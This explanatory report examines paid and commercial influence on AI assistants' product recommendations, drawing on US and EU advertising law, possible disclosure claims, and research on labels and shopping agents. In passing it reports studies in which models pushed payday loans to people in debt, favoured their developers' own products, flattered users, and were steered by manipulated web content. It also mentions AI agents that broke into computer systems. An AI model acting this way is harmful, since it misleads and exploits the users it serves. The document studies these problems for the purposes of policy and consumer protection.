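Section 317 applies to broadcasters, not AI assistants. But around 1960 the FTC brought payola complaints against record companies under its general power over deceptive practices, and that power covers most kinds of business.

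### Deception under American law

The FTC's power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices. In a policy statement that still guides the agency, the FTC (1983) set out a three-part test for deception. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, the consumer must be acting reasonably, and the point must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Payment is not part of the test, but it can matter a great deal because people may trust a recommendation less if they know that someone paid for it.

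A company can deceive people about the basis of a claim even if the claim is true. A television commercial seemed to show Rapid Shave, a shaving cream, softening sandpaper so that a razor could shave it clean, but the "sandpaper" was really Plexiglas covered with sand. In 1965, the US Supreme Court held that a false demonstration like this is deceptive even if the product works as described. By the same logic, an operator that secretly took money to recommend a telescope could not defend itself just by showing that the telescope was good.

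In 2015 the FTC applied similar reasoning to native advertising. Its policy treats an ad as deceptive if the format misleads people about its source, even if its claims about the product are accurate. The policy fits a system like AdSteer fairly well, because advertisers pay for particular words in what looks like ordinary advice. It fits less well when money only affects which pages a model reads, because the answer then contains no disguised message from an advertiser.

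The LendEDU case was about selection. The company ran a website that compared student loans and other financial products, and told visitors that its rankings were objective and unaffected by compensation. In a complaint announced in February 2020, the FTC alleged that LendEDU sold positions in those rankings to lenders, and that most of its reviews on another website came from its employees and their families and friends. LendEDU settled before any court ruled on the case, agreeing to pay $350,000 and to stop misrepresenting how it ranked products.

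OpenAI's statement that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers is the same kind of claim, specific enough for evidence to prove it false. If OpenAI sold places in its answers while making that statement, the FTC could bring a case much like LendEDU's without any new rule. Until November, OpenAI's shopping page also said specifically that no partnership influenced product results. An undisclosed deal that moved a partner's products up the list would have directly contradicted that statement. Now that OpenAI has removed it, the FTC would have to argue that the rest of the page implies the same thing, so a legal test based on what companies promise gives them a reason to promise less.

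FTC staff tried to cover this gap in their 2023 guidance on generative AI. Besides asking companies to separate organic from paid content, they wrote that people should know if an answer is steering them to a product, website or service provider "because of a commercial relationship". This standard is broader than payment for a position and seems to include licensing deals. It also applies whether or not the operator has promised anything. But the guidance is a staff blog post for businesses and isn't legally binding.

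The same post mentions unfairness as a second way a practice can break the law. A practice is unfair, whatever the company has promised, if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. An undisclosed payment for a telescope recommendation probably wouldn't meet that standard, but it might be unfair for an assistant to promote payday loans to people in serious financial trouble, as most models did in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

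### The FTC's 2026 proposal

The FTC has since proposed a broader theory of deception by AI companies, although it was responding to political concerns rather than advertising. An executive order of December 2025 told the agency to explain how Section 5 applies when state laws require companies to alter a model's truthful outputs. The FTC responded on 1 July with a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which both sitting commissioners voted for. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) warned that companies that distort outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons could be deceiving their customers, and it criticised Colorado's law on AI discrimination for encouraging this.

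According to the FTC draft described in PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), AI companies have marketed their products for years as tools that aim for the best answer they can give, and people have come to expect that. A company that deliberately designs its system to pursue some other goal without telling people may therefore be deceiving them. The draft's example is a developer that trains a model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. The company can avoid liability by disclosing the other goal, but a line in the terms of service isn't enough, and the disclosure has to be more prominent the further the system departs from what people expect.

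Very little of this depends on the hidden goal being ideological. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, describes the target as undisclosed "ideological or other objectives", and the draft lists profit among the motives that do not excuse deception. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that users might just as reasonably expect product recommendations to serve their own interests rather than those of advertisers or paid partners. If the FTC accepted this argument, an operator that raised a telescope's retrieval score for money would owe users a disclosure even if it had never promised independence. So would an operator that favoured its own shop without being paid to.

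Other parts of the reasoning would be harder to apply here. The draft covers deliberate design choices and excludes errors caused by a model's technical limits, so it probably would not cover an unintended tendency to recommend Brooks over Nike. It probably also would not cover a recommendation that marketers obtained by rewriting their own web pages, because the operator did not steer the answer.

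The draft also focuses on accuracy, but many shopping questions have no single correct answer. If six telescopes would suit the ten-year-old and the assistant recommends the one whose maker paid, it has not suppressed a fact. The FTC would have to argue more broadly that users expect the best output the system can produce, and then show that a recommendation influenced by payment departs from that.

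Moriarty sees another weakness in the draft's reliance on implied claims. In *International Harvester*, a 1984 case about tractors that could spray hot fuel from the tank, FTC staff argued that offering a product for sale implied that it was reasonably safe. The Commission refused to treat such a "pure omission" as deceptive, because that would leave the concept of deception with almost no limits, and it relied on unfairness instead. An operator could make the same objection if it had promised nothing about payments, but not if it had called its answers independent, because that is an express claim.

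A company could also argue that disclosure was not material because it wouldn't have changed what people did. It might cite Salvi and colleagues' experiment, in which a warning and labels did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The argument is weaker if the company made an express promise in its marketing, since the FTC presumes that companies make such promises because customers care about them.

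The FTC does not seem to have issued a final version of the policy statement. After comments closed on 31 July, PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reported that the agency had not said when it might finish the policy. DiResta's later podcast, *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, still described it as proposed. Even a final statement would only describe how the FTC interprets an existing law.

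The FTC is applying similar reasoning to at least one commercial practice. Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026), published on 2 December, describes a separate draft on retailers that set individual prices from personal data such as income or browsing history. Shoppers expect prices to follow the market, so the FTC thinks a retailer that personalises them without saying so may deceive people. The draft covers only pricing, not targeted advertising.

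### Two objections from free-speech advocates

Most critics of the July proposal object to the government judging whether an AI system is biased. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a technology policy think tank, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue that the First Amendment protects most AI answers as non-commercial speech, and that the FTC can't enforce a promise of objectivity without deciding what is objective. In 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced" because that would have meant evaluating the news itself. The three also consider most of the marketing quoted in the proposal to be puffery, vague praise that nobody can prove or disprove, such as OpenAI's remark that it is working to make its systems "more useful and reliable."

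The draft's account of consumer expectations relies on Anthropic's figure that users check important facts in 8.7% of conversations. The draft concludes from this that people overwhelmingly trust AI systems to pursue their objectives. Szóka and colleagues reply, also persuasively, that people may simply be too busy or lazy to check.

But they make an exception for shopping advice, accepting that an answer about products may be deceptive if a hidden financial interest affects it, as the FTC has long held for search engines. The exception follows from their own argument, because checking whether a maker paid for a place in the answer requires only the contract and the software, whereas deciding whether a news answer is balanced requires a view of the news. On the same reasoning, OpenAI's claim about the influence of ads is not puffery, though its claim to optimise answers for what is most helpful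 may be.

Szóka and colleagues also object to the draft's statement that motives are irrelevant, because an economic motive is part of what makes speech commercial and so subject to the FTC's authority. Sayyed (2026), in comments that TechFreedom also published, says it is settled law that motive is irrelevant. The two positions are compatible. A profit motive, such as payment for a recommendation, may help to decide whether the FTC has authority over an answer, but once it does, a company can't excuse a deception by giving a good reason for it.

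Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that a language model has no "unaltered" state for its developer to return to, since every useful model reflects choices about training and instructions. They also argue that requiring a company to announce that it has put ideology before accuracy would force it to condemn itself. They are right that there is no baseline, but this matters less for payments, because a regulator can consider each one separately.

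The three groups accept that the government can sometimes require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information, which would seem to include who paid whom. They also suggest that a law could require operators to publish their system prompts, because the text already exists and operators wouldn't have to take a position to publish it. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. A published prompt would reveal a sentence promoting a sponsor's shop, but not bids in the retrieval software or preferences from training.

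### Payment for rank in the European Union

EU law is more specific. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are illegal in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to show that they misled anyone. Point 11a of the list, which has applied since May 2022, bans providing search results without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement or "payment specifically for achieving higher ranking" of products.

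Under the directive that added this point, payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission on each sale that leads to a higher rank. An ordinary listing or membership fee doesn't count unless it is meant to secure a better position. This partly settles the argument over OpenAI's old Instant Checkout. A fee on purchases would make the results paid only if it bought merchants a better place, so a flat fee would not.

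It is less certain whether an assistant's reply is a search result under point 11a. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology a company uses to present them. That could include the order and emphasis of products in a paragraph. A parent who asks an assistant for a telescope is also doing much the same thing as one who types the question into a search engine. The definition is harder to apply if the assistant names only one telescope, because the reply has no other products to rank it against. A regulator could still argue that naming one product and leaving out nine creates the greatest possible difference in prominence.

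An older entry on the same list, point 11, bans editorial content in the media that promotes a product if a trader has paid for the promotion and this is not clear. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a fashion magazine's piece about a shopping event at a clothing retailer, which had supplied free photographs. The court held that giving a publisher something of value, even free images, can be payment if it has a definite link to the publication. A product feed also contains free photographs, but American payola law exempts material of this kind. If an assistant's answer counts as "editorial content in the media", the same feed might therefore be payment in Europe but not in the United States.

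The Digital Services Act defines an advertisement as information that an online platform presents "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information". The definition doesn't require a separate box, so in principle it could include a paid sentence in the middle of an answer. But the act defines an online platform as a service, such as a social network or marketplace, that stores what its users supply and spreads it to the public. A service that writes an answer for one person doesn't fit that description well. Search engines are a separate category under the act, and the largest must keep a public archive of the ads they show once the European Commission has designated them.

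The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 protects companies that depend on a platform. It requires search engines and online marketplaces to describe the main factors that determine ranking and how important each one is. If businesses can pay directly or indirectly to influence their rank, the description must include how they can do so and what effect it has. If the regulation covers ChatGPT's shopping results, OpenAI's help page may not be detailed enough, since it gives almost no weights for the ranking factors. The regulation defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites. That definition fits an assistant better when it searches the web than when it answers from memory. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a plan to simplify digital law.

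A proposed Digital Fairness Act could fill some of these gaps. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the fourth quarter of 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* page. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) lists undisclosed advertising by influencers and chatbots in customer service among the consultation's subjects. Neither subject quite covers a paid recommendation in an assistant's answer. The law firm Goodwin (2025) thought the act could enter into force by late 2027, and noted that most chatbots have minimal obligations under the EU's existing AI Act.

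Britain kept rules based on the same directive after leaving the EU, and even the visible ad may need a clearer label there. OpenAI uses the word "Sponsored", which official advertising guidance warns is too ambiguous, according to Mondaq's *Advertising In ChatGPT* (2026).

### Four arrangements

The table shows how the two most relevant tests would apply to arrangements that could change which telescope an assistant recommends. The entries are inferences from those tests, not rulings.

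| Arrangement | US law on deception | EU ban on undisclosed payment for rank |
|---|---|---|
| A maker pays the operator to retrieve its page first | Probably covered, especially if the operator claims independence | Probably covered if it makes the product more prominent |
| The operator licenses a magazine's telescope guide | Covered if the operator misleads users about how it picks sources | Usually not covered, because the magazine pays nothing |
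| A sponsor pays for an instruction in the system prompt | Probably covered, unless users know that the assistant works for a seller | Probably covered |
| The model prefers a brand because of its training | Probably covered if somebody bought the preference | Covered only if somebody bought the preference |

Paid retrieval is close to what LendEDU did, but the payment might not change a particular answer. If the maker's page would have come first anyway, the user lost nothing. Under payola rules, the station would still have to announce the payment, and the EU ban also depends on what the payment was for. In an American deception case, the operator could argue that the payment wasn't material, but that would be hard to sustain if it had told users it accepted no such payments.

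A licensing deal's terms matter more than its size. A $250 million contract that gives an AI company the right to use a newspaper's articles creates no obvious duty under either test. A much smaller contract that guarantees the newspaper a place in shopping answers might create one if the newspaper accepted a lower fee in return, because the EU rules treat a publisher's concessions as possible payment. Even then, Point 11a would apply only if the newspaper's own articles counted as the products being ranked, since the maker of the telescope that the guide praises has paid the operator nothing.

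A sponsor's instruction in the system prompt is easier to attribute because somebody wrote it, and the operator could hardly blame the model for following it. In September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea that AI agents act on "wills and desires of their own", according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. Ferguson was discussing agents that had broken into computer systems, but the same view would make an operator responsible for a sales pitch it had ordered.

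The two tests differ most when a model's preference comes from training. The EU ban doesn't apply without a payment. American law requires neither a payment nor an intention to deceive, so an accidental preference could still cause legal trouble for a company that knew of it. Suppose an operator's own tests showed that its model named the operator's shop far more often than users' needs could explain, and the company kept advertising its recommendations as free of any preference for its own services. That claim would be false however the preference arose. If the company had advertised its answers only as "helpful", the FTC would have a much weaker case.

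A preference that someone had paid for would be easier to condemn but harder to find. PYMNTS points out that the FTC has no test to tell a deliberate distortion from an honest mistake. But the agency can order companies to hand over information. In 2025 it required seven chatbot companies to report on safety, data handling and how they make money, according to PPC Land. A similar order could cover the contracts, prompts and training records that outside auditors can't see.

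## What could a disclosure truthfully claim?

Some claims an operator can make about its answers are much stronger than others. "This unit is an ad" depends only on a single box on the screen, while "this answer is free of commercial influence" depends on everything the model has learned from. The table lists five possible claims, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Statement | What would make it true | Evidence that could support it | Who could check it | What it leaves out |
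|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This unit is an ad" | An advertiser paid for the unit | The label and the billing record | Anyone can see the label, and an auditor can confirm the payment | Everything in the answer itself |
| "No advertiser paid to appear in this answer" | Nobody bought a mention or a place among the sources | Contracts, bids and accounts | An auditor with access to the accounts | Free product feeds, licensing deals, the operator's own products, outside marketing |
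| "Our ad system passes nothing to the system that writes answers" | No data travels from one system to the other | Code, access permissions and logs | An engineer with inside access | Staff decisions about training, prompts and sources, and payments outside the ad system |
| "No commercial relationship of ours affects the answer" | The answer would be the same without any of the operator's deals | Contracts, plus repeated tests with each deal switched off | An auditor who can see the deals and run the tests | Outside marketing, and perhaps the operator's own shop |
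| "This answer is free of commercial influence" | No commercial interest changed anything the model learned, read or received as an instruction | None that would be enough | Nobody | Nothing |

The order is rough because the statements about payment and about the ad system don't imply each other. A telescope maker could buy a place in the answers through a private contract, outside the ad system. The ad system could also identify the winning ad to the answering model so that the answer leads smoothly into it, even if no advertiser had paid for a mention.

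The statement "No advertiser paid to appear in this answer" would still be true if a telescope maker had paid to keep a rival out, or if a trade association had paid the operator to emphasise telescopes in general. An operator could cover both cases by stating that nobody gave it anything of value to change what the answer recommends, emphasises or omits.

### Where companies' promises fall on this scale

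Until November 2026, OpenAI promised on its shopping page that product results were not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". This came close to claiming that no commercial relationship affects the answer, although it covered only product results. OpenAI now states there that "Product results are not ads", which is at the weak end of the scale because it classifies the results without disclosing what influenced them.

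OpenAI's general promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers covers more than its technical descriptions do, because it includes decisions that staff make outside the ad system. OpenAI states in its help pages that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. Awan described ads as both technically and visually separate from answers, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*. Separate systems can still exchange data, so neither description rules out an effect on the answer.

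In November 2025, OpenAI also promised that Shopping Research, a ChatGPT tool that recommends products, would show no favouritism despite the company's deals with retailers such as Walmart, Etsy and Target, as Modern Retail (2025) reported. A company can keep a promise not to favour retailers for being partners, but it probably can't truthfully claim that its partnerships have no influence on the results. OpenAI takes in Shopify's catalogue, for example, to change the answers so that shops' products appear more accurately and completely.

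Anthropic's promises cover several points on the scale. According to Qiu and Mei, the company says users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations with Claude, advertisers will not influence the responses, and Claude will not include third-party product placements that users didn't ask for. The term "third-party" leaves out Anthropic's own products. In Parikh's tests, Anthropic's models recommended those products far more often than other companies' models did.

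Perplexity promises that advertisers can't pay to appear among its related products, which is a claim only about payment. Microsoft describes where Copilot's ads appear, which is a claim about the ad unit. Meta discloses that it may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads across its platforms, but Qiu and Mei found nothing in its official material about whether anyone can pay for a place in the AI's responses.

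### Why an operator can't rule out all commercial influence

An operator whose model was trained on the web has no way to support a claim that its answers in general are free of commercial influence. The claim may well be true of an answer that explains how to add fractions, but it would also have to cover answers that recommend telescopes.

The direct test would compare the model with one trained on the same web without the marketing. An operator could remove manufacturers' pages fairly easily, but it would also have to remove reviews by people who earn commissions, articles that repeat press releases, and forum posts by unpaid enthusiasts who first heard of their telescope through an advertisement they may not remember. A filter strict enough to catch all this would remove much of what people have written about telescopes, so the resulting model would differ from the original for many reasons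 besides marketing.

Preferences from training affect shopping answers. OpenAI says the factors ChatGPT uses to choose products include responses the model generates before it receives any new search results.

Marketing can also influence answers after training. Qiu and Mei report that in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments, changes such as adding quotations and statistics made a source up to about 40% more visible in generated answers. In Nestaas and colleagues' tests with Microsoft's Bing, manipulated web content made the assistant 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera. Outsiders could use the same methods on an assistant that carries no ads, and its operator might never find out.

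An operator can show that switching off a particular contract changed nothing in 10,000 answers. More testing wouldn't let it claim that its answers are "free of commercial influence", because that claim also covers contracts between other parties, which the operator doesn't know about, and preferences that it can't switch off.

An operator that wanted to claim as much as it could support might write:

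"Nobody gives us money, discounts or anything else of value to change what we recommend, and we give no preference to partners or to our own services. Merchants and publishers supply some of the information we use. Our models learned from web pages that include marketing."

The operator would need contracts and test results to support the promises about payment and preference. If tests showed the model naming the company's own shop more often than users' needs could explain, the operator would have to retrain the model or drop the promise about preference.

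### Four forms of disclosure

An operator could label a passage, attach a note to each source about its commercial ties, publish a list of partners and ranking factors, or let an independent auditor report on the system. The table shows which routes of influence each kind of disclosure can cover.

| Route of influence | Label on a passage | Note on each source | Published list | Independent audit |
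|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad inserted into the text | Yes | No | Only in general terms | Yes |
| Payment for retrieval | Rarely, because the effect has no single location | Yes, except for pages left out | Only in general terms | Yes |
| Licensing deal or product feed | No | Yes, except for pages left out | Only in general terms | Yes |
| Instruction in the system prompt | No | No | Yes, if the operator publishes the prompt | Yes |
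| Preference from training | No | No | Only if the operator has measured it | Partly |
| Marketing by outsiders | No | Only ties that the operator can discover | No | Partly |

Labels suit ads that stay intact, such as the finished ads in Xu and colleagues' design. They fail when a payment changes the emphasis of a whole answer, because there is no sponsored phrase to mark. Qiu and Mei's example is retirement advice that subtly favours actively managed funds over index funds.

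A note beside a citation could tell the parent that the operator pays the magazine, or that a review site earns a commission on each sale. Such a note suits licensing deals, which a "Sponsored" label would misdescribe.

Notes would also help where an AI agent gets its information from outside tools. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined servers that supply agents with data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Only 579 of the 101,363 open servers showed evidence of advertising. Of 6,499 ads collected from 226 servers, just 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, 30.0% named the advertiser, and 5.5% explained why the server had chosen the ad. About 65% of the links hid their destination.

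A label in a tool's response is only text in the model's input, and the model may leave it out of the answer. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose attaching a structured note to each paid item that lists the advertiser, the reason the item was selected, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The user's app would display the note whatever the model wrote. According to Digiday, OpenAI's dots already have an activity view where users can follow what the assistant is doing. Such notes could appear there.

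The proposal relies on server operators to declare their own payments. On about half of the 226 servers, the operators had inserted the ads themselves, so a rule that covered only advertising networks would miss many operators. Software could detect some undeclared payments, because affiliate links often contain an identifier for whoever earns the commission.

OpenAI's shopping page is a partial example of a published list. It names Shopify and several ranking factors, but gives few details about how they are weighted and no full list of partners. A better list would include what each partner supplies, who pays whom, and how much the arrangement changes recommendations in tests. It would still describe only the system in general, so the parent couldn't use it to find out whether a deal had changed a particular answer.

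An audit covers the most routes, because an auditor with inside access can compare answers with and without an influence. Users would then have to trust the auditor. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation on conflicts of interest, describes the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, when many accounting firms had come to earn more from consulting than from auditing, often with the same clients. An AI company that chose and paid its own auditor would create a similar conflict.

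### Does disclosure protect people?

Telling people about a conflict of interest can leave them worse off. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), the article behind part of the dissertation, showed this with jars of coins. Some of the 147 students acted as advisers, who examined each jar closely and suggested its value. The others saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own estimate. The researchers always paid these estimators for accuracy, but they paid some advisers for accurate estimates and others for high ones. They told only some of the estimators about the conflict.

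| Average result | Adviser earned more from accurate estimates | Adviser earned more from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser earned more from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

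Advisers exaggerated about twice as much when the estimators knew of the conflict. They may have been making up for the distrust they expected, or felt that the warning made exaggeration fair. The gap between advice and estimate grew by about $2.50, but the advice itself had risen by $4. The loss in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

One weakness of the experiment was that students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and distrusting it could make an estimate worse. Cain's dissertation describes a follow-up in which 261 people estimated the prices of houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. They exaggerated more with disclosure even though each advised the same estimator for four rounds. *When Sunlight Fails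 to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) develops these results into a broader account of when disclosure backfires.

Some laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that it works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. An assistant's users can also switch to a competitor, but only if they discover that the advice is bad.

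If disclosure led to more biased answers, the change would probably come from the operator's staff, who might approve a stronger sales instruction once a label was in place. The language model itself earns no commission and feels no guilt about misleading people. Salvi and colleagues' experiment with e-books couldn't test whether staff would do this, because the researchers told the labelled chatbot to persuade people in the same way as the unlabelled one. The labels and warning had no statistically significant effect on how many people chose a sponsored book.

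Participants in that experiment could also swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept it. After the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, and by less in the other two. Those three groups included the one that had seen the warning and labels, so the labels apparently hadn't given people everything they wanted to know.

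General warnings seem weaker still. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after showing them an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read a vague warning that the source might be trying to influence them, and others read which way it was trying to push them. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that among 2,610 people who used an AI system that tended to flatter them, warnings about the flattery slightly reduced trust in the system but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

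Labels affect where people want an ad to be. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed the same short ad at four points in 258 chatbot answers and asked people to compare the versions. They converted the replies into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so 0.25 is neutral. People preferred an unlabelled ad late in the answer (0.352) to one after it (0.281), but they preferred a labelled ad after the answer (0.364) to one late in it (0.252). An operator that follows only users' ratings therefore has a reason to put unlabelled ads inside the answer, and a labelling rule would remove that reason.

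Publishers also have an incentive to make labels easy to miss. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) cites a study of 800 adults in which only 9% recognised ads that looked like articles. The people who recognised the ads trusted the publisher less.

### When the reader is a shopping agent

AI agents respond to the word "Sponsored". For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop where an agent chose one of eight products arranged in two rows. They generated 500 pages for each of eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges. Because they assigned the badges at random, differences in product quality can't explain the badges' effect. The table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

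| Model | With a "Sponsored" tag | With an "Overall Pick" badge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

All three models marked down sponsored products and strongly favoured those that the shop itself endorsed. The lower figures don't mean that advertising fails, because an advertiser usually buys a better position as well as a label. Allouah and colleagues fitted the choices to a formula in which each product has a score U:

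P(product j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

For GPT-4.1, the "Sponsored" tag lowers U by 0.248 and a place in the top row raises it by 1.045. If an ad moves the 10% product from the bottom row to the top, its weight becomes 0.1 × exp(1.045 − 0.248), or about 0.222, while the other products keep their combined weight of 0.9. Its chance is then 0.222 ÷ (0.222 + 0.9), or about 20%. Without the tag it would be about 24%. (This ignores the displaced product.) The label offsets some of the benefit of the better position, but the ad still roughly doubles the product's sales.

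The results give platforms an incentive to promote products with badges instead of ad labels. A shop that labels a paid product "Sponsored" loses some purchases by agents, but it would gain purchases by giving its "Overall Pick" badge to whichever product earns it the highest commission. A rule that covered only ad units would miss this practice, because the badge isn't an ad unit. The experiment doesn't show that any shop awards badges this way.

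Agents may also distrust ads less when working for the seller. Pouryousef and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wadi and Ma in which agents penalized a "Sponsored" label less when their system prompt identified them as acting for a booking platform.

Users can change some of these tendencies. Telling an agent to ignore a product's position made little difference, but adding an instruction to put price first reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards showing how each agent responds to position, price, badges and sponsorship. Developers would have to repeat the tests with every release to keep the dashboards accurate.

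### Would anyone read a full disclosure?

A full list of the commercial ties behind the parent's answer could be longer than the answer, and most parents would skip it. It might include a product feed, a licensed magazine, two review sites with affiliate links and a forum that carries advertising.

But a disclosure can work even if few people read it. Few shoppers are likely to compare versions of OpenAI's help page, yet the change to its wording became public within days. Search Engine Roundtable learned of it from a post by Juozas Kaziukėnas, who had seen it on AI Visibility Journal. Competitors, journalists and regulators have reasons to read disclosures that customers ignore, and software can read structured notes for everyone.

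The operator could also keep the visible disclosure short by showing only the ties that matter most. A line under the telescope answer might read, "In our tests, this maker's paid listing raised its share of recommendations from 30% to 36%." The parent would learn about the payment and roughly how much it matters. The operator would have to fix the baseline in advance, or it could choose whichever comparison gave the smallest number. It would also need a threshold for leaving ties out, which could leave dozens of small influences undisclosed.

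### Banning some influence, or all ads

If people can't correct for a conflict of interest they know about, removing the conflict may protect them better than disclosing it. Moore, one of the researchers behind the coin experiment, argues in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that the conflicts are the real problem and that people should look more at eliminating them.

The case for a ban on sponsored advice is strongest where a bad recommendation can do serious harm. A label telling someone in debt that a payday lender sponsored the advice would be accurate, but the person might take the loan anyway. Maier and colleagues' debt test showed that the person can't rely on the model to avoid recommending such a loan. A regulator could prohibit operators from accepting payment to influence advice on debt or health, and enforce the rule by inspecting contracts.

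A ban on all commercial influence would be unworkable. It would cover accurate product feeds as well as bribes, and no operator using a model trained on the web could comply with it. A workable ban, like a workable definition of "organic", has to specify the payment or practice it rules out.

An operator can also refuse all advertising, as Anthropic has promised to do with Claude. That removes the temptation to adjust answers for advertisers' benefit, but it also removes a source of money for serving people who can't or won't pay for a subscription. OpenAI defends its ads by saying they help fund free and low-cost access. Each company's position suits its own business, but operators do face this trade-off.

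An ad-free assistant still needs disclosures, because its operator may license articles, receive product feeds and sell its own services. The operator could usefully publish which companies it has contracts with and how often its models recommend its own products.
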